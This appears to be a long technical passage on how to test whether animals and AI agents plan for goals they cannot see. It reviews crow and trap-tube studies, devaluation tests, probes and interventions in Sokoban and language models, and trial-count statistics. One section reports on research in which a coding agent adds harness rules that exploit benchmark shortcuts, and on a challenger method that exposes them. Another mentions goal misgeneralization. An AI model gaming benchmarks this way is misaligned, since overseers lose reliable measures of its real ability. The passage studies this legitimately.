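In the third experiment, three of these crows had to remember apparatuses instead of tools. In the stick version, one stone was in a tube and another was in a platform box, and the crow's stick could get only the one in the tube. The crows scored 18, 17 and 16 out of 20, so all three passed at the first opportunity. None passed the stone version within 20 trials, and only one did within 60.

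The stick scores are impressive, because these crows had never had to choose between two apparatuses in the study. But they had learned in training that sticks go with tubes and stones with platforms. Only one tube was available in this version, so a crow could have succeeded by matching its stick to the tube. Boeckle and colleagues did not rule out this matching rule in their study with swapped tools either. Both the matching rule and planning would also have solved the stone version, but the crows mostly failed it. Gruber and colleagues suggest that holding a stone may take more attention, or that the crows had less practice with stones.

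Another possibility is that the crows decided as they went along. In 2017, a crow could carry its tool to one apparatus, look at it and move on to another without penalty. Gruber and colleagues reanalysed that year's results without these trials. In the stick version, two of the six crows still beat chance, Aretha (12 out of 14) and Freddie (14 out of 18). Dropping the trials may have made the crows look better, since the birds were probably least sure in them. The 2018 results, which include Saturn's perfect score and Triton's 16 out of 20, are less open to this explanation because looking at one apparatus before moving to another counted as a mistake that year.

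Gruber and colleagues call this the "first conclusive evidence that birds can plan several moves ahead while using tools". The study is good evidence that some crows remembered where unseen tools and apparatuses were and used those memories to choose, but weaker evidence that they worked out consequences. A crow could pass by learning to fetch a stone when food is on a platform and a stick when food is in a tube, and combining these rules with the pairings from training. Linking rules backwards from the food comes close to planning, and some would call it planning. But "conclusive" seems too strong, because the crows had already practised matching the tools to the apparatuses.

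### Tubes with traps

The trap-tube is the best-known test of whether an animal understands what a tool does. The animal uses a stick to push food out of a clear tube and has to push it away from a trap in the middle. If the experimenter then turns the tube over, the trap is harmless. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (Wenke, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) summarises studies in which most chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and New Caledonian crows that had learned the task kept avoiding the harmless trap.

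This suggests that the animals had learned a rule about how the trap looks. But an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so even one that understood the change would have no reason to behave differently. In a better test, an animal that follows the old rule loses the food. In one later version, the experimenters blocked both ends of the tube so that the food could leave only through a hole, and a few chimpanzees and crows solved it.

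Wenke and colleagues built a version for software agents, in which the agent moves a tool on a 12 × 12 grid to clear its path to a reward. Agents with an added incentive to explore solved the basic task in all five training runs, but they failed every altered version except when the alterations happened to reproduce the original task. Wenke and colleagues also trained agents on a mixture of alterations and tested them on each kind.

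| What changed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Positions, sizes and orientations | 2% |
| Colours | 0% |
| The tool exchanged appearances with another object | 40.2% |
| All three | 24.4% |

The agents had trained on all three changes together, which may be why they did better on that combination than on new positions or colours alone. These results are from 2019 and are a poor guide to current agents. They also show less about causal understanding than the comparison with animals suggests, because the alterations tested new layouts and appearances without changing what the tool did. After the third kind of change, even an agent that planned would have had to try the objects to discover which one was now the tool.

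A test of a new causal relation must let the agent learn the relation before it chooses, without showing it the key being used on the box in room A.

### Goals destroyed or made worthless

Preparing for a goal that has been removed is a mistake, and researchers have long used trials without the goal to tell habits from goal-directed actions. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which Adams trained animals to press a lever for food, then paired the food with a drug that made them ill. Adams tested them with the lever but no food, so that they could not learn during the test that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Animals that had not trained for too long pressed less.

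An animal might press less only because it feels unwell or full. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controls for this by testing each mouse twice, once after it drinks its fill of the flavour it has been working for and once after it drinks a different flavour. A mouse that is only full should press less both times. After limited training, the mice pressed less after drinking the flavour they had been working for than after drinking the other one.

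Preparing also has to mean giving up something the subject wants, so the apple that the crows never took would be a poor alternative. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, people played a game for coins until the experimenters announced that the container for one kind was full. Each further response cost one cent, so continuing to collect those coins lost money. In the two-room test, preparing means giving up the small coin beside the keys.

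*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a similar test for software agents, and *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified it. An agent learns to reach two end points, with rewards of 4 and 2. The researchers then cut the first reward from 4 to 1 and train the agent only in a small zone around that end point. The agent should now head for the second end point from anywhere outside the zone. MuZero failed the original test, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 did poorly on the simplified one, although all three learn a model of their environment. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that the regular versions of PlaNet and Dreamer still failed, while modified versions adapted.

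Having a model evidently does not guarantee that an agent will use it well. Wan and colleagues compared three simple agents that learned models, and only one adapted. One of the others failed because it updated its estimates only for its current location, so the change near one end point never affected its choices elsewhere. The scores were also misleading, because an agent without a model earned 1 by continuing to go to the devalued end point, while the two agents that had models but failed to adapt mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

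An agent can also pass a removal trial without planning in the usual sense. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, discuss one way to do this. An agent with a successor representation stores how often it expects to reach each later state s′ from its current state s, giving less weight to distant ones. It calculates the value of s by combining these numbers, M, with the current rewards, R:

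V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′).

Suppose the stored number for getting from "holding the triangular key" to "triangular box open" is 0.9, and the reward in the box, R, is 1. Holding the key is then worth 0.9. When the agent sees the box emptied, R falls to 0 and so does the value of the key, so the agent takes the coin. It makes this choice using the stored number, without working out where the key leads.

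Changing which states lead to which can expose this method, because the stored numbers are then out of date. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a simple way to compare this kind of change with a change in rewards. People first learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. Then, starting from the second picture, they find that either the rewards or the third pictures have been swapped. Both swaps should change their preference between the two first pictures, but an agent with a successor representation will change its preference only when the rewards are swapped.

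People find changed sequences hard too. Musial and colleagues tested 130 light drinkers on a longer task of this kind, set in a virtual apartment. The participants adapted well when rewards changed, but when the connections between places changed, they switched to a new path no more often than people switched by mistake in a control condition. Musial and colleagues think a form of successor representation is the most likely explanation, though people may just learn about rewards faster than about connections. Since people can plan, failing such a trial does not prove that an agent cannot plan.

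### What a failure means

An agent can fail after any of these changes for reasons unrelated to planning. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* points out that a crow capable of elaborate reasoning might still make mistakes because of its motivation, perception or failure to inhibit an action. A software agent might mistake a star-shaped hole for a round one, drop the crowbar, or not know what a crowbar does.

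A subject that doesn't change its behaviour in a removal trial may not have noticed that the goal was gone. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in people in *The evaluation of devaluation*. They trained 107 students to press keys for rewards, then told them that one reward would now lose them money. Most responded much less for it, but 36 changed their behaviour less. Students who still rated the devalued reward relatively highly tended to change less (a correlation of 0.32). Some apparent habits may therefore have been misunderstandings, though the correlation leaves much unexplained. The group's average rating had fallen sharply, so only individual checks could have revealed the problem.

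As in the object-permanence tests, matched trials with the goal in view help to explain a failure. For a held-out goal, these four kinds of trial separate the likely causes:

| Trial | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| New box in view, right tool already in hand | To perceive the box and handle the tool |
| New box in view, choice of tools | To know which tool works, as well as the above |
| Familiar box hidden, choice of tools | To remember a box and choose without seeing it |
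| New box hidden, choice of tools | All of these |

Suppose an agent choosing between two tools scores 96% with a familiar box in view, 90% with a familiar box hidden, 88% with a new box in view and 52% with a new box hidden. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of s means that it knew the answer in 2s − 1 of the trials, which gives 92%, 80%, 76% and 4%. If hiding the box and changing the box made the task harder independently, the agent should have known the answer in 0.80 × 0.76 / 0.92, or about 66%, of the trials with a new hidden box, for a score of 83%. Its score of 52% suggests that it has particular trouble working out a new choice from memory. If it had scored only 55% with the new box in view, its failure with the box hidden would be almost no evidence about planning.

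Trials with the goal in view can also teach the agent the answer. Once it has opened the new box with a crowbar, it can reuse that pairing, so the hidden trial is no longer held out. The tester can use a fresh copy of a software agent for each trial, but with animals, different individuals have to take the two kinds of trial.

Researchers studying CoinRun and similar games make related checks. Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal from one that dies or gets stuck. In one of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests and trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this game in which at most three chests are within reach, so an agent carrying more than three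 keys is probably collecting them for their own sake rather than just playing badly. Wan and colleagues judge an agent's response to a changed reward only if the agent had mastered the original task. They can also train it everywhere with the new reward to check that it can learn the new task.

### Generating changes automatically

Testers can make only the changes they think of, and a held-out task may share a misleading regularity with every task the agent trained on. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using one AI agent to look for changes that undo another's gains. In the study, a coding agent edits a language model's harness (the prompts, memory and tool-use rules that turn the model into an agent) to raise the harness's score on a benchmark. The coding agent may add a rule that works only because of how the benchmark presents its tasks, such as looking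 for a table's units in the line just above the table.

In their method, CHASE, a "Challenger" agent then writes a program that changes the presentation, for example by reordering the fields in search results. Automatic checks test whether the questions, answers and scoring stay the same. If the new presentation removes much of the edited harness's advantage over the original, and does so again on fresh tasks, CHASE keeps it, and later harnesses have to do well on it too.

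On Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial accounting tasks with known shortcuts, Zhu and colleagues compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve, a method that checks its edits on held-out tasks.

| Harness | Original tasks | Shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.89% | 15.22% |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% |

Without the shortcuts, HarnessEvolve's gain over the unedited harness fell from 11.70 points to 3.04, so testing on held-out tasks had not prevented reliance on shortcuts. CHASE's gain rose from 5.29 points to 23.08, but even CHASE failed most of the tasks without shortcuts.

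Results on established benchmarks are less clear. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about US Treasury documents, a change to the format of search results turned an early harness's gain of 8.16 points into a loss of 5.10. But CHASE and HarnessEvolve scored nearly the same on the 76 questions reserved for the final test, at 68.86% and 69.30%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, a formatting change cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.57 points to 3.81 and CHASE's from 11.43 to 10.48. That test used 21 tasks with five attempts at each, so HarnessEvolve's drop amounts to five of 105 attempts. CHASE had also used this formatting change while choosing its harness, and HarnessEvolve had not. A change that was new to both would have made the comparison fairer.

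The same approach could find cues that the designer of a simulated two-room test had missed. One program would alter the wallpaper, the lighting or the order in which objects load, and another would confirm that the same key still opened the box. If the trained agent's lead over a blind baseline then shrank, the agent had probably been relying on whatever the program changed. This search would not reveal a conditional association, because the correct key for each box stays the same. To reveal one, the program would also have to change what the keys do or whether the box is worth opening, and then work out the new correct choice.

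## Evidence of planning from inside the agent

Two agents can make the same choice on every trial a tester devises and still arrive at it in different ways. While a tester studying a crow can only devise more trials, one studying a program can also record and alter its network's activity at the decision point.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something, such as which box is in room A, from an agent's internal activity. An intervention changes that activity to see whether the agent's behaviour changes as a result. A network may not use the information a probe finds in it, so researchers need an intervention to show that it does.

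### A puzzle-solver with time to think

The most thorough work of this kind uses Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban using only reward as the training signal. The network was model-free, meaning that its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels, while an agent built to simulate future moves solved 84%.

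They then made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board did not change during these steps, so the network gained only computing time, yet it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. The medium levels were a sensible choice because a smaller network whose memory was wiped at every step had failed each of them ten times.

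Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour, and one of their criteria was whether the agent used extra time well. But a network that does not search might also improve with extra time. Their network passes information mostly between neighbouring squares, so the extra steps could just have let information about a distant wall spread across the grid.

### Reading the plan and changing it

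*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a similar agent, trained on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. To count as planning, the agent had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also answer "never". The smallest probes saw only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square. If g stands for those numbers and w_k for the weights the probe has learned for answer k, the probe picks the answer with the highest score

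l_k = w_k · g.

With five possible answers, the probe has 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself. Bush and colleagues checked this by training other probes on the board instead of the network's activity, and those did far worse. The check matters because a Sokoban board contains everything needed to work out the solution.

The decoded arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps, which helps explain why the extra time in the earlier study was useful.

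Bush and colleagues then changed the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. On the squares of the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity:

g′ = g + w_never.

At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that led along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

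| What they changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the random vectors, but the probe's weights did better in every comparison. The change of direction applied to only one square and stopped once the agent or box had made that move. The network therefore had to find the rest of the long route itself, which is much better evidence of a plan than forcing a single move would be.

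The agent also formed routes in levels unlike those in training, including levels with five or six boxes and levels where it was missing from the board and could not move anything. When a new wall blocked its route, it found another route. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it switched in three of the five examples shown and kept to the longer route in the other two. These are illustrations from hand-made levels, so they do not show how often the agent adapts.

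In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how such a network builds its routes and found that 59 of its 96 channels (sets of numbers laid out like the board) stored future moves. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels.

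Some of the network's weights encode how each move changes a position. They extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If the route runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and removes the last few steps, so another route can replace it. This is close to directly observing a network computing the consequences of its actions. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same basic parts in four other networks.

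An agent trained by reward alone may therefore be able to plan, although Lind's associative account may still be right about ravens or about a particular program.

Sokoban's goals are always in view, so the network never has to remember where a target was. These results therefore do not show that it could plan for a target it could no longer see.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

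In some clear cases, a probe finds information in a language model that the model barely uses. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second. At the line break, a probe could often predict the word that would end the second line. This looks like planning a rhyme in advance.

Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the ending to the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. It had almost no effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models they tested, although the probes had worked on them too. Replacing the activity at the word "fright" did change those models' rhymes. These models apparently referred back to the first line when producing the rhyme, much as the ViZDoom agent kept the column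 in sight.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested an earlier claim that models plan which animal to put in a story. A probe could predict the animal fairly well from Llama-3-8B's activity at the end of the prompt. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced that activity with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, fewer than 10% of the stories in any model switched to the new animal, and most kept the original.

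They therefore count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to prepare for it. For instance, Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which fits the later word "accountant". Suppressing the model's internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

The second condition fits a hidden-goal test well, since taking a key is a preparatory step. But a learned link from "accountant" to "an", which could be a conditional association, would satisfy both conditions. Hanna and Ameisen showed that the effect runs partly through intermediate features instead of directly from the noun to the article. The link is therefore less simple, but this does not show that the model compared the consequences of writing "a" and "an".

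### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. It received a text map showing the walls, the goal and its own position, and chose one move at a time. The maps ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes.

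In one set of maps, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in 100% of trajectories. This is weaker evidence of planning than it appears, because the prompt told the model to get the key first if a door was in the way.

When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of trajectories, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it still explained what keys were for.

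In a third set, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of trajectories. This was not a mistake, because taking that path added no steps, just as avoiding a harmless trap was not a mistake. Arghal and colleagues also ran the same maps without the key but do not report how often the agent took that path. Some of the excess over 50% could therefore come from a preference for the path itself.

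They trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activity just before it began to reason. A small neural network correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It usually marked the goal's true square as a goal, but it also marked several neighbouring squares as goals. On 11 × 11 maps, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

The agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map 82.5% of the time. Of its mistakes on the real map, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. They may be right, but in an open room two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance. A comparison with random mistakes would have shown how many.

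Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves.

| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Random guessing is too easy a baseline. Routes often continue in the same direction, so a probe that had learned only this pattern would predict five moves correctly far more often than 0.1% of the time. A better baseline would have been a probe trained on the text of the map, similar to the probes Bush and colleagues trained on the board.

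The interventions did not settle whether the model had a plan. Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity on a map with the agent or goal in a different place, then inserted it into one layer at a time. None of the 456 attempts changed the model's move. Replacing the activity in every layer across the text of the map did change it, but that is much like giving the model a different map. The information may be spread across layers, so the failed attempts do not show that the model had no plan.

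They had also tried maps where fog hid everything more than three squares away, including the goal. GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and walking into known dead ends, as did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model that OpenAI has since replaced. They dropped this version, so all their probe results come from maps where the goal was visible.

### Looking ahead in the open

If an agent can consult a simulator, testers can observe it looking ahead without decoding its internal states. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models from 2024 and 2025 try actions in a copy of the environment before taking them. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake, finding a location in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The copy followed the same rules as the real environment, so its predictions were accurate.

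| Model | Cases with at least one simulation | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.1% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2% | 40% | 34% |
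| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, and only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one or two points. Some models rarely called it, but Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every case and lost eight points. Requiring models to simulate before acting lowered their average performance on every task. Models often got stuck in loops, simulating and replanning without making progress.

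These results are a poor guide to what current models would do, but they show why calling a simulator doesn't prove that an agent is planning. The agent can look ahead and then ignore or misread the result. An agent that rarely calls the simulator may still be planning, because it might predict the outcome internally. Better evidence of planning would be a choice that changes when the simulated outcome changes.

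In the two-room test, a simulator could also leak the goal. If an agent in room B can simulate walking back to room A, it will see which box is there. To prevent this, the tester would have to build the simulation from what the agent says it remembers, or limit the simulation to room B.

### What a probe on a hidden goal would have to show

A probe that decodes the goal proves little if the goal leaked into the agent's input. Let H be the agent's internal activity at the decision point, O everything it perceives then, and G the goal. In an agent without memory, H depends only on O, so it can contain no more information about the goal than O does:

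I(H; G) ≤ I(O; G).

The memoryless agent scored 65% with the help of a shadow, and a probe on its activity could also reach 65%, even though the agent remembered nothing. Similarly, we should expect to be able to decode the box from a language model's activity if the model can still read the description of room A.

The probe must therefore first beat a classifier trained on the agent's input. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses this kind of control, comparing a model's hidden states with its surface text and other observable data. The probe should also work in houses it was not trained on. In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), a linear decoder read a language model's hidden states well on familiar material but scored only 0.583 after a change in the mechanism that the states described.

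A probe that passes these checks shows that the agent remembers the box, but any agent that does well on a properly hidden test has to remember it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) proves more generally that if two environments call for different actions in the same state, the memory of an agent that is near-optimal in both must distinguish the environments. This holds whether the agent plans or relies on conditional association.

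Evidence of planning has to come from what happens inside the agent between remembering the goal and making the choice. A tester could look for it in the two-step chain described earlier, where one key opens a cupboard containing the crowbar the agent needs and the other opens an empty cupboard. The next table shows what the tester should find in each kind of agent if the agent has never encountered this chain before.

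| Finding in room B | Leaked cue | Conditional association | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe decodes the box | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The probe beats a classifier trained on the input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the represented box changes the choice | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Swapping the represented contents of the cupboards changes the choice | No | No | Yes |

An agent that relies on a leaked cue could also produce the third finding, because the intervention may alter its representation of the cue. The fourth finding is the most informative because only what each key would lead to has changed, while the box, the keys and the agent's memory of the box stay the same. The chain has to be new because, with practice, an agent could learn a rule that covers the cupboards too. The tester also needs random changes of the same size for comparison, as in the Sokoban study, and changes to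 irrelevant memories, which should not affect the choice.

Researchers could turn Sokoban into a hidden-goal test by training the network on levels in which the targets vanish after a few steps, and then adding a wall across the route once the targets are gone. Without the wall, the network could work out a route while the targets were visible and then follow it. If the probe decoded a new route to the place where a target used to be, and changing that route changed the agent's moves, the network would have planned for a goal it could not see.

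## Combining the controls in one test and scoring it

An agent that passes one control may be using a shortcut that a different control would reveal. A tester therefore needs to include several conditions in one test and compare the agent's scores across them.

The two-room test can include six conditions. Each trial takes place in a new house. In room A, the agent looks at a box containing a reward worth 1. The program then moves the agent to room B and resets its pose. A tray there holds a triangular key, a square key and a coin worth 0.1, and the agent may take one object back to room A. The program pairs every arrangement of the tray with each box equally often.

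| Condition | What the agent meets | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A triangular box | Triangular key |
| Tools swapped | A square box | Square key |
| Memory removed | Either box, but the program erases everything the agent stored in room A | The key that fits |
| Goal destroyed | Either box, but someone empties it while the agent watches | Coin |
| New pairing | A box with no keyhole, which a crowbar can force open. Earlier in the trial, the agent learned which key opens a cupboard with a crowbar in it and which opens an empty one | The key that leads to the crowbar |
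| Goal in view | Either box, visible from room B through a window | The key that fits |

### What each agent should score

The next table gives the expected score for six kinds of agent.

| Agent | Standard | Tools swapped | Memory removed | Goal destroyed | New pairing | Goal in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a leaked cue | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Fixed preference | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
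| Most frequent answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Last-seen search | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Conditional association | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Planner | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that each agent uses only the method named, applies it without error, and guesses between the two keys when the method gives no answer. They also assume that no agent saw an emptied box or the crowbar chain in training. The leaked cue is the shadow from the earlier example, which allows a score of 65%. When the box is in view, the cue-reading agent can read it.

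The agent with a fixed preference always takes the triangular key. The agent that gives the most frequent answer takes it too, because every test house has blue walls and the blue houses in training usually held the triangular box. The last-seen searcher heads for the door to room A, where it last saw the reward, and takes whichever key is nearer that door. If the correct key were always the nearer one, this agent would score 100% in every condition except the one with the emptied box.

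Standard trials alone would make a poor test, since four of the six agents score 100% on them. Swapping the tools catches the two agents that always take the triangular key. Removing the memory exposes the leak, because all the other agents drop to 50%. Only the destroyed-goal and new-pairing trials separate conditional association from planning. The goal-in-view trials help explain failures.

The fixed-preference and most-frequent-answer agents have identical rows, so this test cannot tell them apart. The tester could separate them by adding houses with yellow walls, which usually held the square box in training, because only the most-frequent-answer agent would switch keys. The last-seen searcher looks the same as an agent that guesses between the keys until the tester sorts its choices by position.

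Some agents that don't plan could also match some of the planner's scores. One that prefers coins would get 100% when the goal is destroyed but fail nearly everything else. An agent with a successor representation, which stores how often each state leads to others, could also pass the destroyed-goal trials but would probably fail the new pairing. An agent that had learned rules for emptied boxes and crowbar chains in training would match the planner in every column.

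Averaging the columns would lose most of this information. Suppose 90% of the trials are standard or swapped, 5% use the destroyed goal and 5% use the new pairing. The planner then averages 100% and the agent with conditional associations averages 92.5%, which a reader could easily take for planning with a few careless mistakes.

### How many trials it takes to beat 65%

Suppose an agent chooses correctly in 16 of 20 standard and swapped trials. An agent that guesses between the keys would do this well only 0.6% of the time, so the result easily passes the usual test against chance. But an agent that reads the shadow would do this well 12% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out the leak.

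To plan a test that can rule out the leak, the tester needs the score to beat (p₀ = 0.65), the true score worth detecting (say p₁ = 0.80), and two error rates. A one-sided 5% level means that an agent with a true score of 65% passes at most 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that an agent with a true score of 80% passes 80% of the time. The number of trials is then roughly

n = [z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

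where z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that match those two rates. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, gives the same formula for comparing a proportion with a fixed value. Putting in the numbers:

n = [1.645 × 0.477 + 0.842 × 0.4]² / 0.15² = 1.121² / 0.0225 ≈ 56.

Against a baseline of 50%, the same calculation gives only 15 trials. A tester who planned only to rule out guessing and then discovered the shadow would have about a quarter of the trials needed.

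NIST's *Sample sizes required* explains that the formula is approximate because it treats the number of successes as normally distributed, when it follows a binomial distribution. The approximation makes little difference here. An exact calculation gives 55 trials with a pass mark of 42, which an agent that succeeds on 65% of trials reaches 4.9% of the time and one that succeeds on 80% reaches 80.3% of the time.

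The formula also treats the 65% as exact, but the tester usually estimates it by running a memoryless agent, and that estimate has some error. Comparing two measured scores of 65% and 80% with the same error rates takes about 109 trials for each agent. This is usually practical with software, and it is much safer than treating a baseline from 20 trials as error-free.

### Why 56 runs are not 56 subjects

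Running one model seven times in each of eight houses gives 56 trials, but the seven runs in each house are not independent. If the model misreads the tray in one house, it will probably misread it every time, so the later runs add little information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent. On one reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

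In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how similar repeated runs are. They gave 16 language models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The median correlation between runs on the same problem (ρ) was 0.744 across models.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction. With m runs per group, the effective number of trials is

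n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ were 0.744 in the two-room test, 56 runs in eight houses would give as much information as 56 / (1 + 6 × 0.744), or about 10, independent trials. Running the model once in each of 56 houses would take the same number of runs and avoid the problem. The correlation in this test could be quite different, since Zhou and colleagues measured single answers to coding problems at one low setting of randomness. A tester can estimate it by running the model two or three times in each house in a pilot.

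The right correction depends on what the tester wants to know. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all the runs made the margins of error about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems. Testers of planning nearly always care about new houses, so pooling risks making them overconfident.

Testing one trained network in 56 different houses gives evidence about only that network. Copies of a network have identical weights, unlike crows, which differ in their genes and experience. A claim about a training method needs several networks trained from different random starting points, and a claim about language models in general needs many models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that when researchers rank 11 to 20 models, tests set at the 5% level give false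 positives 8% to 12% of the time.

Copies are still useful for comparing conditions. The tester can save the agent's state after it has seen the box, then run one copy with the box left intact and another after someone empties it. The copies are identical up to that point, so any consistent difference between them comes from what happened to the box.

### Thirty synthetic agents and two impostors

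Even with a complete table of scores, the tester has to infer an agent's abilities from its results. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, tested a method for this on O-PIAAGETS, the object-permanence battery described earlier. To check the method, they invented agents with known abilities and had colleagues infer those abilities without being told them.

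Their method starts from a "measurement layout", a diagram that connects the demands of each task to the abilities an agent needs. A task might demand that the agent spot a small ball, cross a ramp and remember for four seconds where the ball went. For many of these demands, the layout assumes that

P(agent copes with the demand) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand)).

An agent whose ability equals a demand meets that demand half the time. Good eyesight cannot make up for an inability to climb ramps, so the layout multiplies the probabilities of meeting each demand. It also allows for a bias to the left or right and for random errors. A program then searches for the abilities that best explain the agent's passes and failures. If an agent fails to find hidden balls but copes with ramps and long distances on other tasks, the program attributes the failures to poor object permanence. This is the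 triangulation in the title, and it needs results from only one agent.

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 real entries in the Animal-AI competition, using 69 simple tasks. It gave plausible estimates of navigation and eyesight, but nobody knew the entries' true abilities, so the researchers split into two teams. Team A invented 30 synthetic agents and generated their results on 2,188 tasks. Team B, which knew the battery but not the agents, built the layout and wrote a diagnosis of each agent.

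| Type of agent | Number | Example | Team B's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | Passes every task half the time | All correct |
| "Achilles heel" | 11 | Tracks hidden objects but usually fails when there is lava | Mostly correct |
| Context-specific | 12 | Finds hidden balls in the cup tasks only | Partly correct |
| "Fraudster" | 2 | Goes to where it last saw the ball | Both wrong |

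Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was particularly good at finding isolated weaknesses, such as trouble with lava or ramps, or a pull to the right. The layout also predicted results on held-out tasks. For 21 of the 30 agents, its predictions were more accurate than using the agent's overall success rate. They were equally accurate for four agents and less accurate for five, including both fraudsters.

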